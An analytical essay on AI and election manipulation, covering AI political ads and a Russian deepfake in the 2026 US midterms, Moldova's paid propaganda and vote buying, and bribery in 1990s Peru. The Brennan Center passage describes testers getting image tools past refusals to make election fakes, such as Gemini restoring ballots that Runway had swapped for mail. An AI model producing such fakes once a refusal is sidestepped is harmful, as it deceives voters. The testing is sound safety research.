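The flood of AI deception that many people had expected in the 2024 elections did not come. In January of that year, the World Economic Forum had ranked false information, made worse by AI, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The same month, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a call in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them to skip the state's primary. But when Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI.

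Far more AI-made political advertising appeared in 2026 than in the 2024 cycle. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, finds AI-made advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for AI visuals, and takes spending estimates from the tracking firm AdImpact (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By May it had found 33 advertisements with about $20 million in spending, and by early September 164 with just under $80 million. By mid-October the total was 220 advertisements and more than $137 million, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). The project had identified less than $50,000 in spending for the whole 2024 cycle. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*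 (Deck, 2026) reported a later total of $187 million from the journalism institute Poynter.

These sums were spent on promoting the advertisements, mostly on showing them to people. They are a poor measure of how much of the work AI did, since an advertisement with one AI-made image counts in full. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put spending on all advertising for the cycle at more than $7 billion by late October, so advertisements made with AI accounted for less than 3% of the total.

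Wesleyan's researchers are sure that they undercount advertisements made with AI, because they can spot an obvious fake but not a script that a chatbot drafted. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* gives an example of an obvious fake, an advertisement in the race for governor of Maine that showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. The undercount also makes the difference between the parties harder to interpret. Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the advertisements in the October count and Democrats for 12%. Republican consultants do report using AI more often than Democratic ones, as Greenwood notes, but a party that favours lifelike fakes of its opponents will also be overrepresented in a count that relies on spotting fakes.

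James Talarico, a former schoolteacher and the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent subject of AI videos. In March the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a video in which a fake Talarico talks to the camera for more than a minute. Dale's *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico* described it as the party's first deepfake to show a candidate talking in a lifelike way for so long. Citizens for Sanity, an outside group, then posted six AI videos mocking him within several days. In one, PolitiFact reported, the fake Talarico credits somebody with helping him reckon with his "whiteness" while a woman hurries three children past him. Most viewers would presumably take this as a joke, but the campaign committee's video is closer to forgery.

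Only 27% of the advertisements in the October count carried a label disclosing the use of AI. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state laws. More labels might not help much, because disclaimers do not seem to stop false advertisements from persuading people, according to Schiff, a researcher quoted by Reuters. In a survey that Greenwood cites, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Campaigns made such videos anyway, either because they thought the videos would work or because the videos were quick to make and got attention.

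### The Talarico video

The most serious fake of the campaign came from abroad. On October 20, the day after early voting opened in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a young man who seemed to be a former pupil of Talarico's accused him of sexual assault. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, until X suspended the account that had posted it. Most of these details come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by Jessica Brandt, who once ran the intelligence centre on foreign influence that the administration later cut back.

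Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that specialises in fake whistleblowers. In 2024 the group had spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate. The real former pupil denied the story and said the videos were fake, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026).

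The morning after the video came out, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, also repeated it, although the pages it cited did not mention any such accusation. In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms.

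The usual explanation is a data void. When someone asks a chatbot about current events, it typically searches the web and summarizes what it finds. A day after a new accusation appears, the search may find only people repeating it. The candidate may not have issued a denial yet, or only a few sites may carry it, and newspapers may still be checking the accusation. A careful person would notice that no reliable outlet had reported such a grave charge, but a chatbot may present it as fact unless its developers have trained it to treat thin sourcing as a warning. Brandt wants companies to have their chatbots tell users when little information is available, as many search engines already do.

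But a data void does not fully explain AI Overview's answer. If none of the cited pages mentioned the accusation, the software must have got it from an unlisted source or from the wording of the question.

Few people would ask a chatbot whether the accusation existed unless they had already heard it. The main danger is probably that a voter who has seen a dubious video sensibly goes to check it and comes away more confident in it, because the chatbot has turned an attempt at rebuttal into a repetition of the falsehood.

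X removed the account within a day, researchers quickly identified the group behind it, and the former pupil spoke up. These responses worked without a government ban, although a strict defender of openness might not count the suspension as a success. A 2019 Texas law made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate, but it could hardly deter an anonymous group working for a foreign state. Brandeis's condition that there be time for a reply was only partly met. The two weeks left until election day were enough for most voters, but people who voted early on October 20 or 21 could not take their ballots back.

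### Whether propagandists aim at chatbots

If Russian groups write for chatbots on purpose, the Talarico case is an early success for a new kind of propaganda. Maxwell (2025), in *Russia Is 'Grooming' Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*, wrote that Russian propaganda mills had "pivoted" from human readers to AI models. He relied on a NewsGuard test in which all ten leading chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network.

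Alyukov and colleagues disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). When they asked four chatbots about Kremlin claims, only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claims were doubtful. The chatbots referred to these sites mainly when answering obscure questions that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite such sites because better sources are missing, and that there was little sign of successful manipulation. Brandt draws on their work when she says it is not clear that Storm-1516 was deliberately targeting chatbots.

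Storm-1516 probably wasn't targeting AI systems, at least not mainly. Its video was made for people to watch and share, and it appeared on a platform with many human users in the first days of voting. With so few human readers, the Pravda network is more likely to be targeting AI systems deliberately. The difference matters to AI companies because they can block a list of known propaganda sites, but that wouldn't stop an accusation that starts with a new account on X.

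Tests on older claims gave better results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), published in August, NPR reporters put questions with false premises to popular chatbots and search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June. The chatbots mostly rejected the planted claims. NPR judged the answers against fact-checks from NewsGuard, so somebody had already published corrections of these claims. That is probably the main difference from the Talarico case, and it suggests that chatbots are weakest in the first day or two of a story. They also have trouble with sources that governments have tried to block. In July, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported that chatbots were citing a Russian outlet under European sanctions.

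### Fakes on request

The Brennan Center, a legal and policy institute in New York, tested chatbots between February and August and repeated some of the tests in October. Ahmed (2026), one of the testers, describes the work in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. His team pressed six chatbots to agree with false claims about rigged voting machines and mass fraud, using questions modelled on the profiles of real election deniers. None of the chatbots agreed, but there were small errors in the rebuttals. Claude, for example, wrongly stated that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

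The tools did much worse with images. Every tool the team tried produced some convincing fake, such as a person stuffing a pile of mail ballots into a drop box, or a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Testers got round some refusals easily. Runway, a video and image generator, made the requested picture of ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail, and Gemini put the ballots back when the testers asked. By October, Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark to its images, and Meta's AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had improved and answered such requests with cartoons. This is probably the most useful result for policy, because it shows that a company can block realistic fakes without refusing every request for an election image.

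The team asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, and most got it wrong, even with images they had made themselves. They still failed after a California law began requiring free public tools for detecting AI images.

Poor detection also leaves more room for what the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend. As fakes become common, a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is fake. In August 2024, Donald Trump wrongly claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated. *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, reports five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans on whether such claims help politicians. Politicians who dismissed a real scandal as misinformation regained some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The video result may no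 longer hold, because the experiments took place before anyone could get a lifelike video from a chatbot. People who have since watched dozens of fake videos of Talarico might be more likely to doubt a real one.

The liar's dividend is one way propaganda can protect corruption. A journalist who obtains a recording of a bribe now has to prove that it is genuine as well as explain what is on it.

AI companies can also catch abuse that outsiders would miss. On October 8 OpenAI reported that it had banned the accounts of two foreign operations. Iranian operators had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write copy for them, and had placed almost 100 articles in real outlets, mostly small or medium-sized. The operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted hardly any notice. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that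 used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operation ran a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. A few of its claims spread widely enough that officials had to deny them.

In both cases, the operators got attention by borrowing the credibility of a real newspaper or a plausible institute. Russia had used the same method in 2020, when it hired unwitting freelance journalists, and AI mainly saved the operators the trouble of finding writers. OpenAI can report only on people who use its products, not on those who run open models.

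### How much it could have changed

Of all the ways AI could have affected the vote, chatbot conversations are the easiest to put a limit on. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a survey by the Pew Research Center in which 8% of American adults reported using a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. The largest effect on a yes-or-no question in the persuasion trials was the 21 points from one open conversation about basic income. If every one of those adults had a conversation that persuasive, support for the favoured side would rise by:

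0.08 × 21 = 1.7 points

In a two-person race, this would narrow or widen the gap by about 3.4 points, enough to decide a close Senate seat. But that is a very generous upper bound. It assumes that every chatbot pushes every user towards the same side, whereas the six that the Brennan Center tested argued for the truth about election fraud, and nobody has found a chatbot that campaigned for one party in 2026. It also assumes that an effect measured minutes after the conversation lasts in full until polling day, and that a vote for a senator is no harder to change than an opinion on basic income.

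More realistic numbers give a much smaller figure. In the 2024 trial with real presidential candidates, about 4% of American participants reported changing their voting intention. Four per cent of the 8% of adults is about 0.3 points. If that faded as the attitudes did in the same trial, about 0.1 points would be left after a month, before subtracting the people a chatbot had moved the other way. Most users were not asking for advice. Bode and Groome report that Jonathan Nagler of New York University looked at records of real chatbot use and found far more factual questions, such as when the election is, than questions about whom to vote for.

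Two things could push the number back up. The calculation assumes that people who use chatbots for election information vote as often as everyone else. If only half of all adults voted but all of these users did, they would make up 16% of voters and the upper bound would double. Also, some people who read Google's AI summaries after an ordinary search may not have told Pew that they used a chatbot. A slant in those summaries could reach many more voters than the 8%, though through a few sentences rather than a long argument.

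Factual errors by AI models may do as much harm as persuasion. In another study that Bode and Groome describe, Kevin Greene of Princeton found that AI models accurately answered most practical questions about voting about 92% to 95% of the time, and did consistently worse in Spanish. An error rate of 5% to 8% is not terrible, but a voter given the wrong deadline may miss the chance to vote. If Spanish speakers get more wrong answers, the errors will not affect both parties equally.

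Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that AI advertisements had not swayed voters but would probably remain in use. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won his race, and Republicans, who made most of the AI advertisements, suffered heavy losses. Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology and had a lot left to try.

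This fits the case that Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, two misinformation researchers, made in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). They argue that a shortage of false material never held propagandists back. There has always been more of it than people care to read, and most voters pay little attention to politics, stick to a few sources they trust and discount messages from the other side. Making falsehoods cheaper or more lifelike does not change this. Simon and Altay also worry that constant warnings about AI make people distrust accurate news.

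But one election can hardly settle the matter. Talarico won, but he might have won by slightly more without the video. If all 850,000 views came from different Texas voters, which is a large overestimate, and 1 in 100 of those voters switched sides, 8,500 votes would have moved. In an election with 8 million voters, roughly the Texas turnout in 2022, Talarico would lose 0.1 points and his opponent would gain as much. No analyst could find a shift of that size in the returns, because polls miss by several points and the national swing to the Democrats was much larger. The Republican losses do not settle the matter either, because a party can lose badly even with good advertisements.

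Without AI, campaigns would have spent the $187 million on conventional advertising, which itself has small effects. Measuring the effect of AI therefore requires comparing an AI-made advertisement with the conventional one it replaced, which is impossible from election results alone. A campaign could make the comparison by showing each version to a random set of districts or viewers. Until someone publishes such a trial, it is fair to conclude that AI advertisements had no large effect in 2026, though a small one could have gone unnoticed.

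### Money for and against AI rules

AI was also a campaign issue, and companies with a stake in it spent money on the outcome, mostly through super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. The largest network, Leading the Future, supports lighter regulation, and its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It raised more than $50 million between August and the end of 2025, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Groups under the name Public First support candidates who favour stricter rules, and the AI company Anthropic gave them $20 million in February 2026. By July, AI-focused super PACs had together spent $43.3 million on congressional races, according to figures from the nonprofit OpenSecrets reported by WYSU (2026).

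Voters who saw the resulting advertisements would often not have guessed who paid for them or why. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement in Utah praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while another in Texas promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". A super PAC has to disclose its donors, and its name appears on the advertisement, so this is not quite astroturfing. But the sponsor of the Utah advertisement was called Think Big, a name that doesn't mention AI, and a voter who liked the message would have had to look up the sponsor to learn that an industry wanted something from the candidate.

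According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the AI newsletter Transformer, the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, but the issue of AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. If so, the results are weak evidence of what the groups' spending achieved. A group can have a good record because it backed candidates who would have won anyway, and in a Democratic year much depended on which party's candidates it chose.

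None of this was illegal, and whether it counts as corruption depends on how broadly the word is defined. The Supreme Court defines it narrowly. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) it ruled that spending money on political messages is protected speech, and in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) it held that independent spending does not cause corruption, because corruption means trading money for official acts. On this view, Leading the Future and Public First are trying to persuade voters, as any newspaper or pressure group does, voters remain free to ignore them, and a government with the power to limit such spending could use that power to silence critics.

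Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Republic, Lost* (2011) that the Court is wrong to look for corruption only in the conduct of individual politicians. The framers of the Constitution wanted the House of Representatives to depend on the people alone, but members now also depend on the few people who fund campaigns, and must satisfy them before they face the voters. Lessig considers this dependence corrupt even if every member is honest and nobody takes a bribe, because the institution as a whole answers to someone other than the public. His argument applies equally to money for and against stricter AI rules.

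An independent advertisement is not corrupt in itself, since its sponsor holds no entrusted power. It could become part of a corrupt exchange if a legislator changed a vote on AI to attract the money or avoid being its target. Lessig's argument is strongest here, because such a change need not involve any agreement or even a conversation. A legislator who has watched a super PAC spend millions against a colleague can decide alone to vote differently. The threat works even if the super PAC wins few races, so the industry's poor results in November do not show that its money was wasted.

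Voters did hear about the general problem. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Discussion of Government Ethics Peaks in 2026, Driven by Pro-Democratic Advertising* (2026) found more discussion of government ethics in federal advertising than in any general election since at least 2012, and a record amount about campaign finance. Openness allows such complaints, and it also allows the super PACs to spend freely. The new Congress's votes on AI will be a better test of Lessig's view than the election results. If members who faced heavy spending vote differently from members who did not, but who have similar districts and earlier positions, the money will have affected votes in Congress as well as what voters saw.

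## Moldova, 2024 and 2025: paid propaganda and bought votes

In Moldova, a country of about 2.4 million people between Romania and Ukraine, one network supplied both the propaganda and the money, and much of the money went directly to voters. In the American midterms, the foreign propagandists and the big political donors were different people with different aims. Moldova has been a candidate to join the European Union since 2022, and Russia has tried to keep it from joining. In October 2024 Moldovans voted on whether to add the goal of EU membership to their constitution, and in September 2025 they elected a new parliament.

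The network's organiser is Ilan Shor, a businessman and former mayor. According to Martinescu's *A Vote at the Fault Line of Europe*, a Moldovan court sentenced him in absentia in 2023 to 15 years in prison for his part in a fraud that took about $1 billion from the country's banks. He had fled in 2019 and now lives in Moscow. The Constitutional Court banned his party in June 2023, and in April 2024 he launched a replacement, the Victory Bloc, at a congress in a Moscow hotel.

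### How the money reached voters

Moldovan police accused Shor in October 2024 of running a $39 million vote-buying scheme, with more than $24 million arriving that month. The figures come from the authorities of a government that Shor was trying to bring down. All parties and candidates together declared spending €2.7 million on the 2025 election, according to *Republic of Moldova, Parliamentary Elections, 28 September 2025* (2026), a report by ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the OSCE, a European security organisation. Even a quarter of the alleged $39 million would be about three times that amount.

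Organisers ran much of the scheme through the messaging app Telegram. They coordinated voters in dozens of groups and used bots, programs that answer messages automatically, to sign up supporters and assign tasks. *Interfering from Exile* (Nazari, Kubś and colleagues, 2025) describes what seems to be a coordinated network of accounts on five platforms promoting one such bot. The scheme also needed local organisers and activists. Leaked planning files that Martinescu analysed assign a coordinator to every district. For the poor southern district of Taraclia alone, they list 44 meetings in 26 settlements and a target of about 600 activists.

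The money came through Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank that serves the defence ministry and is under Western sanctions. The governor of Gagauzia, an autonomous region in the south, signed an agreement with the bank that promised pensioners €100 a month, about half the average pension. Organisers reportedly offered them another €20 to €30 for each protest they attended.

By 2025 organisers were moving the money by a longer route. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Hybrid Threats to Democratic Processes in the EU’s Eastern Neighborhood*, they sent roubles through Promsvyazbank and converted them first into a cryptocurrency called A7A5, then into another foreign currency and finally into Moldovan lei. They mobilised activists through Taito, an encrypted app that hides users' identities and transactions. Tens of thousands of people reportedly installed it.

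Nobody has a reliable count of the people who took money. EDMO's *What You Need to Know About the Election in Moldova* puts the number paid through Taito at more than 130,000. But ODIHR cites the police chief's figure of 138,000 "accounts and transactions" since the 2024 votes, and one person can have several of these.

The bribes may have come close to deciding the referendum, which passed with 50.35% of the vote. About 1.5 million people voted, so Yes won by roughly 10,500 votes, and 5,250 people switching sides would have reversed the result. If the network paid 30,000 people to vote No, and this changed one in six of their votes from Yes to No, the bribes moved 5,000 votes and cut the Yes lead from about 20,500 to 10,500. The one-in-six figure is a guess. Some people surely took the money and voted as they liked, since a buyer cannot easily check a secret ballot, and many in pro-Russian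 areas would have voted No without being paid.

### Posting for 3,000 lei a month

Paid posts are easier to check than bought votes, because the person who wrote a post can send in the link. According to *Kremlin’s Digital Army (II)*, published by Ziarul de Gardă, the newspaper's reporter Măriuța Nistor joined a training group for Victory Bloc "communication activists" in April 2025 under the name Ludmila. The group grew to 260 people. In May the organisers invited her to join a project called InfoLider, whose members had to hide any connection with the bloc.

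InfoLider paid its members according to how many posts they published. Russian-speaking "curators" issued topics every couple of days, and members submitted links to their posts to a Telegram bot for approval. The monthly target was about 100 posts. Members who published more than 80 could earn 3,000 lei (about $170), while those who published 30 to 40 earned 600 lei. Curators also wanted "personal" posts to make the accounts look authentic, but warned that recipes would not count. Nistor submitted 29 links in June and received about $130 in cryptocurrency for two months.

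An undercover BBC reporter, "Ana", also joined the network through a link from a whistleblower. *How Russian-funded fake news network aims to disrupt election in Europe* (Marocico and Mirodan, 2025) describes the secret online seminars she attended with 34 other recruits. A coordinator offered her 3,000 lei a month, and the instructions included posting that President Maia Sandu was facilitating child trafficking and that the government planned to falsify the election.

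The coordinator also offered Ana 200 lei an hour to poll people in the street for a non-existent organisation and secretly record supporters of the pro-Russian opposition. The recordings would serve as supposed evidence of fraud if the governing party, the pro-European Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS), won. Ana filmed the coordinator asking on the phone for money from Moscow to pay "salaries". Marocico and Mirodan also found the coordinator's photograph on the website of Evrazia, a Moscow-based organisation linked to Shor. Britain, the United States and the EU had sanctioned Evrazia for allegedly bribing Moldovans to vote No in the referendum. Shor and Evrazia did not answer the BBC's questions, and the Russian embassy in London denied any interference.

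In *Paid to post*, the American Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) traced 253 accounts that had published 28,708 posts and drawn 55 million views. That is about 23 views for every resident of Moldova, but the total includes repeat views, views from abroad and probably views by the members themselves, who had orders to like and share each other's posts.

The posters were also very cheap. A curator put their number at just over 200. If 200 people had earned the full 3,000 lei every month from February to September 2025, their pay would have come to:

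200 × $170 × 8 = $272,000

That is about 1% of the money the police say arrived for bribes in October 2024 alone. The estimate leaves out curators and trainers, but it suggests that writing posts was a small part of the operation's cost, so a chatbot that wrote them for free would save Shor's network very little money.

### What AI contributed

AI mainly helped untrained people write propaganda. Ana and her fellow recruits learned to make posts with ChatGPT. Their trainers suggested pictures with some satire but warned against using too much AI, because posts should feel "organic". Ziarul de Gardă's account of Nistor's months in the network does not mention AI, so AI was probably convenient for some members but not essential to the operation.

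Other propagandists in the same campaign used AI for video and translation. ODIHR found networks of fake accounts spreading unlabelled deepfakes and mentions one video that falsely promised a 50% cut in gas prices. It does not attribute these videos to Shor's recruits. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a former chief editor of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova had used its chatbot Claude to turn Romanian-language news, polls and opposition posts into Russian articles. According to Mediafax's *Cum a ajuns sondajul despre Ceaușescu de la București la Sputnik* (2026), the operation also amplified fabricated claims about Sandu before the 2025 election. A professional editor could have done this work without AI, though more slowly.

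None of these investigations describes AI handling the bribes. The Telegram bots assigned tasks and collected links, which ordinary software can do. A language model could plausibly take over more of the curators' job, such as coaching recruits, answering their questions about pay and checking posts in two languages. It would still need a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange to move the money, and it could not check how anyone had voted.

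Replacing the staff with software might matter more for secrecy than for cost. Members of InfoLider cheated by submitting old posts as new ones. When their July pay was late, they complained that they no longer felt like working, and the project stopped for about ten days in early September. Two news organisations placed reporters inside the operation, one with a whistleblower's help. An operation that used software instead of recruits would have no workers to pay and no training group for a reporter to join.

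### Swarms and cyborg propaganda

Two forecasts describe what might replace such a workforce. In the first, the malicious swarm of Schroeder and colleagues, AI agents would run the fake personas. The second is "cyborg propaganda", which Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) define in *Puppets or partners?* as a campaign in which large numbers of real people post AI-written messages from their own verified accounts. An organiser issues one instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill. Software turns it into a message in each participant's usual style, which the participant approves and posts. The software can then monitor reactions and adjust the next instruction.

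Readers of such posts wrongly assume that the real person speaking reached the opinion independently. Cyborg propaganda is hard to regulate because a citizen who posts a borrowed opinion is exercising free speech, whereas a government can ban a foreign network of automated accounts fairly easily.

Moldova looks more like cyborg propaganda than like a swarm, because paid people followed central instructions and some used AI to write. DFRLab found that curators told recruits to put each message in their own words but copy the hashtags exactly. Cyborg software would automate that rewording. But the match is far from complete, because many recruits posted under false identities. Radio Moldova's *Moscow-backed disinformation network targets Moldova's elections* describes hundreds of fake accounts run by real Victory Bloc activists. Kunst and colleagues class hired people with fake personas as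 a troll farm, a much older method. InfoLider is probably best described as a troll farm whose workers had access to ChatGPT.

There is some evidence of true cyborg propaganda elsewhere. Kunst and colleagues cite reporting on LogiVote, a commercial platform that writes a unique comment for each user to post, with confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. They also cite leaked documents from the Chinese firm GoLaxy, which collects data on political targets, profiles them psychologically and generates content at scale. The documents are weaker evidence because those features would work equally well for a swarm of fake personas, and one of the campaigns mentioned, against protesters in Hong Kong in 2020, predates ChatGPT. Both examples show that such tools are in use, but not how many people post with them or whether they persuade anyone.

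No source has documented a swarm in Moldova, though researchers did find an older kind of automation there. EDMO describes dozens of nearly identical Russian comments from accounts with ordinary Romanian names, and DFRLab's *Telegram network seeks to manipulate Moldova’s local political discourse* (2025) covers 39 synchronised Telegram channels with about 17,000 subscribers in total. A good swarm would be hard to detect, so its apparent absence proves little. But Shor's organisers had good reason to use one if it had been cheap and reliable, since by a curator's account they contacted some 22,000 activists and sympathisers to find their 200 posters. They were recruiting in early 2025, and AI agents have improved a great deal since.

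### The state's response

Moldova's authorities first targeted the money, without restricting anyone's opinions. Between July and October 2025, police and prosecutors carried out 848 searches and detained 122 people. According to the German Marshall Fund, the authorities fined more than 30,000 people up to €1,900 each for selling votes, nearly three times the median monthly wage. A new law extended the definition of electoral corruption to include promises of benefits.

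The authorities also restricted what people could see. In 2023 a state commission suspended the licences of six television stations before local elections, citing disinformation. In 2025 state agencies sent about 1,000 takedown requests to online platforms, which did not act on most of them. Neither the agencies nor the platforms published their reasons. IRSEM's *The Last Mile of Russian Interference*, a French study based on fieldwork in 2025, mentions clandestine equipment that let people watch Russian television despite the blocking. It also attributes the success of Russian narratives in Gagauzia partly to a sense of being marginalised, which banning channels would not change.

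The authorities' most drastic measure was to keep parties off the ballot. In August 2025 the Central Electoral Commission refused to register the Victory Bloc, and a court restricted the bloc's four member parties on suspicion of being successors to Shor's banned party. InfoLider's curators then told selected members to delete every trace of the bloc and promote another party, Moldova Mare. On September 26, two days before the vote, the commission barred Moldova Mare, citing bribery and foreign funding. The same day it removed the Heart of Moldova party's candidates from the list of the Patriotic Bloc, the main pro-Russian alliance.

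This was militant democracy, though the official grounds were illegal money and ties to a banned party, not a party's opinions. ODIHR accepted the aim but criticised the way it was carried out. Moldova Mare lost its last appeal a few hours before the polls closed, when even a win would have been too late for most of its voters. The evidence against Heart of Moldova was also weaker than one might expect. The commission had said that it could not conclusively confirm serious violations. The Supreme Court upheld the restriction on a standard of plausibility. It accepted the intelligence service's claim that Shor's organisation had given the party about €1.2 million, partly because the service has legal authority to supply such information. The judges also cited prosecutors and the anti-corruption agency, but a court provides little oversight of an intelligence service if it trusts the service's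 claims because of their source.

The government could reply that bribery often comes to light late, and that a country that waits to act may have to cancel the vote, as neighbouring Romania did in 2024 over an online campaign. Voters also still had a real choice, since nineteen parties and blocs were on the original list of contestants and the Patriotic Bloc stayed on the ballot without Heart of Moldova.

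Other decisions are harder to defend, because they could have helped the governing party without doing much about bribery. The commission tended to split on party lines over contentious questions. It cut polling stations from 30 to 12 for voters from Transnistria, a separatist region under Russian influence. Citing past turnout, it also cut the ballots for these voters from 90,000 to 23,500, and two stations ran out of ballots. Just before the election period, the government announced a payment of €51 to each of 295,000 school students for the new school year. ODIHR considered the payment legal but thought it may have given the governing party an unfair advantage.

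The government relied less on rebuttal, the remedy that defenders of openness prefer. Its departments denied some false stories to journalists but rarely answered specific ones on their own websites or social media. Opposition politicians complained that official warnings about disinformation treated criticism of the government as a threat to peace. More detailed rebuttals would have given voters facts they could judge for themselves and been harder to dismiss as campaigning.

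### Why the results do not show what worked

PAS won 55 of the 101 seats in 2025, down from 63 in 2021 but still a majority. The Patriotic Bloc won 26. The German Marshall Fund concludes that interference did not repeat its 2024 impact, and credits tighter laws, enforcement, public resistance and the network's own rising costs. These explanations are all plausible, but Moldova introduced its measures nationwide and at about the same time, so there is no comparison group for testing them.

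The two votes also differed in kind, since the referendum was a single question about the EU, while in 2025 voters chose among parties, some of which supported membership but not PAS. President Sandu, whose party was PAS, had won re-election in 2024 under the same pressure that nearly defeated the referendum. About 275,000 people voted from abroad in 2025, 79% of them for PAS. Shor's village coordinators could hardly have reached most of these voters, with or without new laws.

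It is also uncertain whether vote buying fell. The police chief told the BBC that Shor's focus had moved from money in 2024 to disinformation in 2025, but ODIHR still found credible evidence of extensive vote-buying schemes. If police are finding fewer bribes, they may have deterred bribery or lost track of money that now moves through cryptocurrency.

Even the halt in InfoLider's payments in August has several possible explanations. Curators blamed errors in the transfer lists and the cost of protests. In the same few weeks, hackers leaked the network's internal messages, people accused its members of stealing money meant for activists, and police searched homes and seized cryptocurrency.

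One party's success suggests that the measures had gaps. Democracy at Home, a nationalist party which had little chance according to polls, won six seats after campaigning heavily on TikTok. It declared only €10,474 in spending. The commission later withdrew the party's public funding over illegal and undeclared financing, but the Constitutional Court confirmed its seats.

Better evidence would have to come from comparing districts within Moldova. If police had raided vote-buying networks in some districts months before others, for reasons unrelated to how those districts vote, researchers could compare how results changed in the two groups. They could also compare districts where a broadcaster had many viewers before it went off the air with similar districts where it had few. Barring a party nationwide two days before an election allows no such comparison, so the ban's effect on the result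 will probably remain unknown.

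## Peru in the 1990s: a government that bribed its checks

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's secret police in the 1990s, paid congressmen, judges and the owners of television channels. Unlike Shor's organisers in Moldova, who could not see how the voters they paid cast their ballots, he could see whether the people he paid did what he wanted. He also kept unusually good records, which are rare evidence of what it costs a government to buy the checks on its power.

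Peruvians elected Alberto Fujimori, a political novice, as president in 1990, during hyperinflation and a war with the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. Inflation fell, the economy grew and the police captured the guerrillas' leader in 1992, which made Fujimori popular. That same year, he closed Congress and suspended the constitution. After he won reelection in 1995, Peru again looked like a democracy. Citizens voted, judges decided cases and private media reported the news, but Fujimori's adviser Montesinos paid bribes to make sure that little of this threatened the government.

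### Receipts and videotapes

Montesinos asked for written receipts and had his meetings filmed, including the counting of the cash. A congressman who changed sides signed a receipt, a letter asking to join Fujimori's party and a promise on his honour to take instructions from Montesinos. The filming meant that nobody could expose Montesinos without being exposed too, and it made it dangerous for Fujimori to dismiss him.

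Peru's Congress later held more than 1,600 of the tapes. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) combined published transcripts with receipts and testimony to work out what Montesinos paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main goal was a third term for Fujimori.

| Who took the money | Usual monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 each | Under $300,000 for a majority in Congress |
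| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 each | About $250,000 for all judges |
| Television channels | $1.5 million for the largest | Over $3 million |

For comparison, a congressman's official pay was about $4,500 a month, plus the same again for expenses. One congresswoman got $50,000 after bargaining for three weeks with advice from her husband, a mayor.

The judges' total is partly a guess, because the receipts add up to only about $100,000 and McMillan and Zoido assumed typical bribes for another 26 judges. Their television figures also don't quite agree. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, got $1.5 million a month and Channel 2 got $500,000. The article's text gives Channel 5 about the same as Channel 2, for a total of $2.5 million a month, but its table lists a $9 million contract for Channel 5. If that contract ran for six months, like Channel 4's, the monthly total was $3.5 million.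 Either way, television cost several times as much as Congress and the courts together.

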